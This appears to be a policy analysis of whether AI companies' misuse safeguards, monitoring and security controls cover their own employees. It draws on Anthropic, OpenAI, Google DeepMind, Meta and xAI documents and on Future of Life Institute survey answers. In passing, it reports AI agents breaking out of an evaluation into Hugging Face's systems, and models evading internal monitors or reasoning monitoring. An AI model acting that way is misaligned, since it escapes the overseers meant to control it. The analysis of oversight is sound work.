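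Employees' private accounts of a policy can also differ from the written version. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the 2026 rewrite of the policy, recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. The commenter was responding to the post's concession that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause under some conditions. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns pausing development rather than staff use, but it is still a reason to rely on a company's written text over its employees' informal descriptions of its safeguards.

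### The six questions

The table lists answers to the six questions from the two versions of the policy with the most relevant wording, along with points from Anthropic's 2026 statements. "Not stated" means version 2.2 does not settle the point.

| Question | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Statements from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard? | Automated misuse detection, with monitored logs | Access controls and monitoring; whether staff face misuse classifiers is not stated | Monitoring of internal agent use; a goal of searching development logs |
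| Which model variants? | ASL-3 models, including outputs used in training | Not stated for unreleased or helpful-only versions | "Frontier agents" |
| Which people? | Internal users at Anthropic and its distribution partners | Employees; contractors not stated | "Insiders", in the goal for searching logs |
| Which route of access? | All internal use | Not stated | Claude Code and "most other forms" of agent use |
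| From when? | When a model reaches ASL-3 | When a model needs the ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Claude Code by February; wider monitoring by August |
| How binding? | "Will apply", but replaced before it took effect | "Will require", with ambiguities left to company officers | A description of current monitoring, and a goal for the log searches |

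## What OpenAI has stated

OpenAI's safety framework requires protections against misuse when a dangerous model goes to outside users. While the model stays inside the company, OpenAI relies mainly on security controls. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's 2023 promise to run misuse detection on its own staff. In 2026 OpenAI added many internal safeguards after concluding that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Most of them protect against the model acting on its own, and few would stop an employee from misusing it.

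### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out how the company handles severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

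A model that OpenAI rates High significantly increases an existing danger. One rated High in biology could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys one.

A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

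Staff could therefore use a High model for months before any release requirement applied, but a Critical model needs safeguards while staff are still building and testing it.

OpenAI uses the word "deployment" for internal use as well as public releases. Its Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. OpenAI has to test these agents for dangerous capabilities, but the testing does not restrict what employees later ask an agent to do.

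### What applies to internal use in each area

For biology models at the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". It lists no protections against misalignment. If a High biology model exists only inside the company, these rules do not require a classifier that blocks an employee's question about pathogens.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and adds safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It explains that a model that can hack well and act autonomously might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The framework gives no number of users at which an internal deployment becomes large-scale, so a small team could work with a High model before these safeguards applied.

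AI self-improvement is the risk category most closely tied to internal use. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Yet OpenAI requires only security controls at that point.

These controls apply to employees, who must log in with multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices and get only the access their jobs need. Some access may require further approval, and OpenAI logs and reviews it. OpenAI also commits to analysing threats from insiders and outsiders, including ways of misusing a model. It has therefore promised to consider the risk that an employee misuses a High model, but none of the listed controls clearly commits it to checking what authorised employees ask the model.

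In April 2025, OpenAI had not chosen its safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified them. It also wrote that its approach would need to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misaligned models. This is the framework's clearest statement about misuse by staff, and it applies in all three areas.

| Area and threshold | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls | Protections against misalignment |
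|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Before external deployment only | Apply to internal use | None listed |
| Cybersecurity, High | For external deployment only | Apply to internal use | Apply to large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement, High | None listed | Apply to internal use | None listed |
| Any area, Critical | Apply during development and must cover malicious insiders; details not specified | Apply during development; details not specified | Apply during development; details not specified |

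### Whether misuse safeguards stop at external deployment

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, reads the High requirements the same way. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he writes that High capabilities in biology and cybersecurity trigger misuse safeguards for external deployment, and that the previous version also addressed misuse only in external deployment. He thinks the main improvement in version 2 is that it considers misaligned models in internal deployment.

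The cybersecurity rules are the best evidence for his reading. In them, OpenAI listed external and internal deployment side by side but assigned misuse safeguards only to external deployment, so the omission looks deliberate.

OpenAI's general rule, however, requires High models to have sufficient safeguards "before they are deployed", without the word "external". Since the company counts some internal agents as deployments, a strict reader could argue that an internal agent with High biology skills needs misuse safeguards before staff use it. But the rules for each area are more specific, and OpenAI uses them to set out which safeguards the risk calls for.

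Even if the strict reader were right, OpenAI would not have to run classifiers on its staff. The framework allows the company to show that it has dealt with misuse through one or more of three claims:

- robustness, meaning that users cannot get dangerous help from the model
- usage monitoring, meaning that OpenAI can stop or catch misuse before the harm grows too large
- trust-based access, meaning that the people with access will not misuse the model

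OpenAI could rely on trust-based access alone for its employees. This would formalize the familiar argument that a company knows and has vetted its own staff. Stein-Perlman's reading therefore holds for the specific requirements, and the broader alternative would change little in practice.

He is less certain about misalignment. He suspects that the internal safeguards for High cyber models may apply only if the model also has what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly attributed the need for internal safeguards to Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This fits his suspicion but does not confirm it, because Astra had by then reached the Critical threshold, where safeguards apply during development anyway.

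More broadly, Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never says how much assurance is enough. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. He found the resulting standard so vague that it "doesn't really say anything".

He also regards biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company offers a model through an API, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model. With employees, this argument depends on whether OpenAI keeps and reads records of what they do. It also assumes that the first misuse is small.

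### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets its legal duties under frontier AI laws such as those of California and the European Union. The framework applies mainly to models released to outside users. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from bypassing oversight mechanisms. The natural example is a model that evades human control. An employee who uses authorised access to ask for dangerous help has not bypassed anything, so the framework's risk assessments probably do not cover that case.

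If OpenAI considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, it may approve the model "for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", and it records its reasons for accepting the risk. This approval determines whether staff may use the model but doesn't specify what they may ask it.

The document gives more detail about security. OpenAI screens and trains contractors as well as employees, and it watches for unusual activity that might reveal an insider threat. Only authorised personnel can access unreleased models through software interfaces, and the company limits the rate of use and monitors it. It presents the rate limits as protection for the models' parameters, but they might also hinder someone who needed weeks of dangerous advice. OpenAI says only that it "may" monitor and log how it grants access.

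When it announced the new governance framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go further than the law requires. The new framework thus adds detail about screening and access but does not change the rule on misuse safeguards.

### Employees and the long-running model of July 2026

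On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* how a limited group of staff had used an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. They used it under monitoring and saw it take unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

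This is good evidence that OpenAI controls which employees can use a new model and will withdraw one that behaves badly. But in this case, the model exceeded the instructions of well-meaning staff. In the redesigned system, the monitor could pause a session and prompt the user to look at what the model was doing, and the user could then let the work continue. This is sensible when the employee wants the model to behave, but it offers little protection if the employee is seeking the harmful result.

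### What the Critical designation changed for employees

OpenAI began changing how staff could use Astra before it formally placed the model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It made the formal designation on 1 September. The designation explains only some of the new controls, because OpenAI had already tightened its training and evaluation environments in July, after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

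In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. These controls included isolated testing environments and limits on the networks and tools the model could use. Many research workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

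OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use of new versions of Astra, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use them more widely as a coding agent. According to the OpenAI system card, the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and tightened access to them. As a result, a researcher might have had to wait longer for the model, with fewer tools and less direct access to its files.

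Once employees had access to Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including outside training and evaluation. Human responders could stop an activity that looked dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had focused on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of models with tools.

The monitoring could catch some misuse by staff. If an employee told an Astra agent to break into another company's network, the agent's actions might look suspicious regardless of whose idea the attack was. A question about pathogens in a plain chat is different, because the model answers it without tools. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, although OpenAI found the model better aligned overall than its predecessor,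 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two dangers and one explicit promise

OpenAI came closest to a general promise about internal safeguards in its post of 18 August, where it wrote, "We apply these safeguards across research and deployment". "These safeguards" refers to monitoring for concerning behaviour, alignment of the model and security measures. The post does not list misuse classifiers for employees' requests among them, so the statement does not establish that researchers face the same filters as customers.

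OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the post that announced the Critical designation, distinguishes more clearly between the danger of a malicious person using Astra to attack critical systems and the danger of Astra taking unauthorised actions without any malicious user. OpenAI wrote that it had to address both during development and before deployment. It added that the second "applies to both internal development and external deployment", but did not say this about the first.

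That addition suggests that OpenAI thought of malicious users mainly as outsiders, though it does not rule out controls on malicious employees. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, had required the approach to Critical models to withstand internal malicious actors too. OpenAI has not explained publicly how Astra's safeguards meet that requirement. It may be relying on access controls and agent monitoring, which might be enough for a small group of vetted staff. An outside reader cannot tell whether the company considered and settled the question of malicious employees, or concentrated on misalignment because of the July breach.

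In the same post, OpenAI describes three protections against misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run during use, and later detection of abuse. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the refusals are trained into the model, they also apply when employees use it, but OpenAI does not make clear in the post whether its internal services include the classifiers.

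Some internal work runs without the full set of safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a model that declined the test questions would seem less capable than it is. OpenAI also reported that it believed, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This implies that the evaluation ran without the protections OpenAI used for its public products at the time.

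OpenAI has extended one of its internal safeguards to customers. For Astra's release on 3 September, it built a misalignment monitor for outside users based on the one it already ran internally. OpenAI is comparing these two monitors when it writes that the system "parallels our internal setup", so the phrase is not evidence that customers' biology or cyber classifiers also apply to staff.

### Whether OpenAI has rewritten the framework

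In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still working on the update on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it first said that Astra might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In its own post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. It does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026.

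It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level, and it did not require OpenAI to publish them in a new version. OpenAI paused some Astra training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could reasonably argue that the August controls provided the specification the framework required. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot compare those controls with the protections the company had decided a Critical model needs, including those against malicious insiders.

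On 28 September, OpenAI published guidance on parts of the problem, proposing that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular use of a model is acceptably safe. The company was also working on a framework to codify these practices.

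The proposal has little direct bearing on ordinary staff use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore do not cover an employee who queries a finished model through an internal chat tool. Even within training, the main concern is a model that misbehaves or escapes its environment.

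OpenAI made a broader statement on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The heading on research is about containing models, and the one on internal deployment is about testing alignment and monitoring behaviour. Only the heading on external deployment mentions misuse. Headings are limited evidence of what a company does, but this division matches the one in the High cyber rules of April 2025.

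IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says OpenAI's employees can connect internally deployed models to the wider internet, the workplace messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal systems. The company responds to the added risk with alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, focusing on models that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. These protections might also expose an employee who used a model to steal company data. The report does not list dangerous scientific advice to employees among the company's priorities.

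### How binding the wording is

OpenAI uses firm verbs in much of the Preparedness Framework, such as "require" and "halt", but its leaders decide whether the company has met the standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Stein-Perlman expects little resistance from any of these bodies and advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do what its leadership wants.

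OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Employees can report possible breaches and request a summary of a model's test results, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. As at Anthropic, how useful this is depends on how specific the rule is. For example, running Astra with tools but without the required monitoring would be a clear breach, while running an internal biology model without a misuse classifier would not be a clear one.

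### Answers to the six questions

In the table, "not stated" means that the documents do not settle the point.

| Question | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Statements about Astra (August and September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard? | Security controls; misalignment safeguards for High cyber models; unspecified protection against malicious insiders at Critical | Staff screening, access controls, rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity | Alignment tests, isolation, access controls and agent monitoring; misuse classifiers for staff are not stated |
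| Which model variants? | High and Critical models; versions that rarely refuse are allowed for testing | Frontier models, with specific access controls for unreleased ones | Astra-based models, including saved checkpoints |
| Which people? | Employees; contractors not stated | Employees and contractors | Not stated |
| Which route of access? | Staff access to models; misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment | Access through interfaces and to the weights | Monitoring covers use with tools; plain chat is not stated |
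| From when? | Security controls during development at High; all safeguards during development at Critical | In place when OpenAI published the document | From 7 August, with further requirements later that month |
| How binding? | "Require", but company leaders decide what is sufficient | Mostly a description of current practice | Stated requirements and descriptions of practice, without a new version of the framework |

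## What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have stated

Google DeepMind is more explicit than OpenAI about the limits of its misuse safeguards. In the April 2026 version of its safety framework, it calls them "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by its own staff. Google reviews some internal uses of its models before they begin, but only if the model might speed up AI research or evade human oversight. Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks, but that alone does not show that their misuse safeguards cover their own staff.

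### Google's capability thresholds

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025 and replaced it with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Both versions centre on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk.

Some of these critical levels concern misuse, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning the power to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The others concern machine learning research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities,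 at about the same cost.

In version 3.1 Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns weapons and another "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight.

Google has two kinds of protection for models that reach a threshold. Security mitigations protect the weights. Deployment mitigations include refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts and fixing jailbreaks, so most of the release safeguards a customer encounters are of this kind.

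### What a safety case review examines

Google already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached critical levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 would extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The extension applies only to the critical levels for machine learning research.

To prepare the safety case, Google first develops safeguards suited to the danger, such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits, alignment training and measures against large-scale misuse. It then tests whether the safeguards work in both internal and external use, through automated evaluations, red-teaming and analysis of possible threats.

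The safety case has to address several matters:

- how far the safeguards reduce the risk
- how likely misuse or misalignment is, and how much harm it would do
- whether anyone could get round the safeguards or switch them off
- the scale of the deployment
- the model's tendencies and any record of similar incidents

A body that Google calls "the appropriate governance function" then decides whether the case is adequate. The deployment can go ahead only if this body finds the added likelihood of severe harm acceptable. If Google later materially changes the case, the case goes back for another review.

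A reviewer could consider a malicious employee, because misuse is on the list. However, Google's example of a good result in version 3.0 is a test suggesting that "external threat actors or the model in question" would be very unlikely to get round the safeguards, and neither category includes an employee with authorised access.

A review of heavy internal use might also come too late, because Google defines the acceleration level that triggers it by what has already happened ("Has been used to accelerate AI development"). Staff might therefore have to use a model heavily for research before the model qualified for review. Google tries to avoid this with alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level, and it may draw on information about its own research progress. The review could still come in time if the alert is early enough.

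### From "large-scale" to "high-risk"

Google did not define "large-scale" in version 3.0, whether by number of employees, agents or queries, or by amount of computing power. Suppose that 40 researchers each run 500 agents, while 10,000 other employees each ask a chat tool an occasional question. The researchers' deployment is larger if Google counts agents, of which there are 20,000, but smaller if it counts people. Google could have used either measure without contradicting its wording.

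Version 3.1 replaced the phrase with "high-risk internal deployments". Google defines ordinary internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". A deployment is high-risk if employees use the model for purposes "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning research.

This is a better test for the danger Google has in mind. The 40 researchers now clearly qualify if their agents are automating AI research, while the 10,000 employees with a chat tool probably don't. Google itself decides which uses are high-risk.

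Both definitions name employees, which makes them more specific than most statements about internal use. They are less clear about contractors. Google defines external deployments as releases to "entities outside of Google", so a contractor who works on Google's premises for an outside vendor could arguably count as internal or external. Neither definition mentions agents that employees run.

The exemption for "further development" also remains in version 3.1, even at the machine learning research levels. A team that trains a new checkpoint is developing it, but if the same team uses the checkpoint to write most of its research code, that looks like a high-risk internal deployment. A research team may do both on the same day, and Google has not explained how it distinguishes the two.

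### Biology and cyber thresholds

Neither version requires a safety case review for staff use on the basis of a model's biology or cyber abilities. In version 3.0, Google described its misuse process as one for "external deployments" and exempted further development, but the exemption did not mention internal deployment, so a reader could only infer that staff use was exempt too. Google made this explicit in version 3.1 by adding the words "not internal deployment".

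Google also added a paragraph about employees who misuse models. The company considers the risk from insiders at its current misuse thresholds "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions, and concludes that "additional mitigations beyond these established safeguards are not required". Google says this is its assessment "at this stage" and that it monitors for future risks of insider misuse.

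Google has considered the risk of its own staff misusing its models and decided that its existing controls on people are sufficient. That is close to the opposite of saying that its release safeguards cover staff. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in 2023 to run misuse detection on its own staff once its models became dangerous enough.

There is a reasonable case for Google's position. The usual argument is that a company knows and has vetted its staff. Google also expects small private deployments to pose substantially less risk than public ones.

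But Google's weapons threshold covers help for people with low to medium resources, who could include an employee acting alone, and the baseline controls do not examine that employee's questions. The framework does not include the analysis behind Google's assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how Google weighed this case.

Neither version would require a review if a Google team built internal security infrastructure with a model that had reached the critical level for cyber attacks but none of the thresholds for AI research or stealth. Google lists this use as an example of a high-risk internal deployment, but the framework requires reviews of such deployments only for models that reach the research or stealth thresholds.

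| Threshold the model reaches | What version 3.0 requires for staff use | What version 3.1 requires for staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level for weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation | Protection of the weights; no safety case review | Protection of the weights, at a higher recommended level; deployment mitigations expressly not required |
| Tracked level for weapons | The threshold did not exist | Protection of the weights; deployment mitigations expressly not required |
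| Stealth and situational awareness | Nothing binding; Google suggested automated monitoring as an illustration | Risk assessment before high-risk internal deployment and periodically afterwards |
| Critical level for machine learning research | Safety case review before large-scale internal deployment | Safety case review before high-risk internal deployment |

Staff may also be using a model before Google has fully assessed its dangerous capabilities. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google makes this assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but the assessment is not a general condition of giving employees access. Google also runs lighter checks on checkpoints during development, which can lead to a fuller assessment.

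Google may still run misuse classifiers on its employees' requests. It says that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter protections than the framework specifies, but the framework gives readers no basis for assuming that it does.

### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 does strengthen Google's protection against insiders in one respect. For models at the critical misuse levels, version 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

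Google's examples include background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk, round-the-clock incident response, and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. The level "may include" these measures, so Google could meet it with a different set.

The danger is that someone steals the weights or changes them without permission. Version 3.1 added protection against unauthorised changes, which matters for staff misuse because further training can remove a model's refusals. This protection would not stop an employee from using a helpful-only model that Google had authorised. A team that investigates insider risk might notice such an employee, but Google has not said that the team would read employees' conversations with models.

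Google's list of changes could mislead readers who rely on it. The list mentions the higher security level and its purpose of protecting against "insider threats", but not the paragraph that rules out additional safeguards against insider misuse or the words that exempt internal deployment. The short note that Google added to its 2025 announcement in April 2026 also omits both.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity, also focuses on the update's security change. It describes Security Level 2+ as especially valuable at a time when companies increasingly recognise insider threats, but does not discuss the paragraph on insider misuse.

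### How binding Google's wording is

The same commentary describes Google as committing to the higher security standard, but the framework's own wording is somewhat weaker. Google "recommends" a security level for each threshold and may accept a lower one if it judges its protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

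Google's rule on reviews is firmer, stating that high-risk internal deployments "take place only after" the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. But the GovAI commentator complains that the new section on governance does not identify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentator also finds external accountability limited, since Google does not specify when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive.

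### What the Gemini model cards report

Google publishes a model card, a summary of how it built and tested a model, with each Gemini release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card published in August, reported that the model had reached none of the framework's critical or tracked levels but had reached the alert thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks. Some of the experts who tested it on weapons got accurate and usable information for every step of both scenarios, but the average scores were modest and the testers had to guide the model to some of the details.

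Google shipped that model with updated safeguards against misuse in both areas. The card does not mention employees, and the channels it lists are customer products, such as the Gemini app and API. It is therefore unclear whether staff used the model with the updated safeguards, or with any, before August. The company relied on the 3.7 results for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), released in September, because it had found no meaningful increase in the relevant abilities. That card does not mention staff use either.

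The gap between Google's rules for staff and for customers is more likely to have practical consequences with Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological information. Google gives the same warning about the tracked level for stealth. The warning is about approaching these levels, not reaching them, and it concerns the model without its safeguards. An employee could be using something close to that version on any internal route that lacks them.

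If Argon did reach all these levels, the framework's cyber and biology levels would not require any deployment mitigations for staff. The stealth level would require Google to assess high-risk internal deployments and, if it found the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Google has built more monitoring for Argon than the framework currently requires. It reported developing "a comprehensive agent monitoring and response platform". According to thezvi, monitors read both the model's reasoning and its actions and can alert a dedicated response team. Google presents this work as AI control, a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned. Like OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, it is more likely to detect misuse through agents than a dangerous question in a chat. thezvi also notes that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it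 has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

The safety case review for internal use may not yet apply to Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. Both findings suggest that Argon has not reached the critical levels for machine learning research, the only levels that require a safety case before high-risk use by staff.

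### Meta and xAI

Meta has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a separate safety report on its Muse Spark model, but the existence of these documents does not show whether Meta's misuse safeguards cover its employees. Google's wording suggests checking whether "deployment" in Meta's documents includes use by staff, and whether any rule for internal use applies to biology and cyber abilities or only to AI research. METR's assessment of agents inside Meta does not answer this question either, because it concerned agents that might operate without human knowledge.

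The evidence for xAI, which makes the Grok models, comes from model cards that refer to its frameworks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) dates from August 2025, when the company was following its Risk Management Framework, which divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. By the time xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April 2026, it was testing for dangerous capabilities under a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The tests covered weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

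"Malicious use" is broad enough to include an employee who asks Grok for help with a weapon, but naming a category of risk does not show that a company has a control for every person who might cause it. The capability tests are not such a control, since they do not filter anyone's requests.

In the 2025 card, xAI said it was "committed to mitigating" the risks of its models, partly by "implementing safeguards", and that it aimed to reduce the risk of severe, large-scale harm. These statements do not distinguish employees from customers, so they do not show whether xAI's filters cover its staff.

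### Answers to the six questions

In the table, "not stated" means that Google's framework does not settle the point. "Not established" is a weaker claim. It means that the evidence above does not settle the point, though the company may have addressed it elsewhere.

| Question | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard? | Background checks and access restrictions against insider misuse; weight security; risk reviews for some internal uses | Not established | Capability tests and unspecified "safeguards"; coverage of staff not established |
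| Which model variants? | Reviews cover models at the research or stealth thresholds; helpful-only versions not stated | Not established | Not established |
| Which people? | "Google employees"; contractors not stated | Not established | Not established |
| Which route of access? | High-risk uses, such as automating AI research; ordinary chat not stated | Not established | Not established |
| From when? | Before high-risk internal deployment, once a model reaches a research or stealth threshold | Not established | Not established |
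| How binding? | Reviews are a firm condition; security levels are recommendations; extra safeguards against insider misuse are "not required" | Not established | A general commitment to mitigate risks; nothing specific to staff established |

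## How the companies answered the same survey question

Company frameworks are hard to compare because each uses its own terms and thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same survey for every company. One item asks what safeguards the company requires when many of its staff use a model. Only Z.ai ticked the option for protections against misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic answered in their own words, and Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have left the item blank.

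### Three questions about internal deployment

A panel of outside experts uses the survey answers, along with public documents, to grade each company's safety practices. Three of the questions concern internal deployment:

- Did outside experts finish testing the model before or after its broad internal deployment?
- What level of safety testing does the company require for broad internal deployment?
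- Which safeguards on a list does it require for broad internal deployment?

"Broad" deployment means many teams have access to the model for normal use. The institute distinguishes it from "development access", where only specific teams are testing the model or developing it further. A company could therefore truthfully report protections against misuse while a small research team queried a model that had none.

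The list has six safeguards, and a company can tick as many as apply:

- protections against misuse, including biological and cyber misuse, that work at "inference time", meaning while the model is answering
- limits on helpful-only models, with temporary access for staff who apply with a legitimate research need
- logs of everything staff send to models and everything the models return, kept for at least 30 days
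- a written plan to start such logging once models reach a capability threshold
- analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity, including harmful use
- live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious answers

Companies can also choose "none of the above" or describe something else. The item on misuse protections is the closest to a question about whether release safeguards cover staff, since a misuse classifier would count. The items on logging and analysis closely resemble the promises in Anthropic's 2023 policy that never took effect.

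The institute emailed the 2026 survey on 20 April. Each company received its own link, which employees could share with colleagues. Companies could skip any question. The institute told them not to include confidential information because it planned to publish their answers in full. Five of the nine companies responded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had answered both surveys in 2025.

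The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the answers do not reflect the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August. The institute also said that it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

### The 2025 answers

Three companies, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2025 edition. Zhipu ticked every safeguard except the plan to start logging later, which it would not have needed because it said it already kept logs. xAI ticked only the 30-day logs.

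OpenAI ticked none of the options and referred to its answer on safety testing. In that answer, it restated its framework's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development and said it had no such models. The answer does not show what protections applied to the models its staff were using, and it omits the framework's requirements for High models.

OpenAI gave the same answers in the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part this time. Google DeepMind answered questions about outside testing but appears to have left all three questions on internal deployment blank.

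Anthropic answered in a box for clarifications on its form for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). It described a "nuanced rigorous approach" in which each safeguard depended on "product surface, classifier and harm type, and use case". This suggests that the listed safeguards cover some internal uses but not others. Anthropic did not say which uses they cover, or whether the biology classifiers that block customers' requests run on any internal tool.

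Going by the column order in the Future of Life Institute's table, xAI ticked misuse protections and limits on helpful-only models, and Z.ai ticked those limits and the 30-day logs. That order would also mean xAI reported no formal risk management for internal deployments, which matches its July answer.

The two companies also appear to have reported different timing for outside tests. xAI said outside experts had finished testing before broad internal deployment. Z.ai said the same about tests for hacking ability, situational awareness and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the model's developers did not intend).

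### What changed in 2026

The table shows how each company answered the question about safeguards in the three editions. "Helpful-only limits" is short for restricted, temporary access to helpful-only models.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not respond | Each safeguard depends on the circumstances | Appears blank, but the institute quotes the 2025 sentence again |
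| Google DeepMind | Did not respond | Appears blank | Appears blank |
| Meta | Did not respond | Did not respond | Appears blank |
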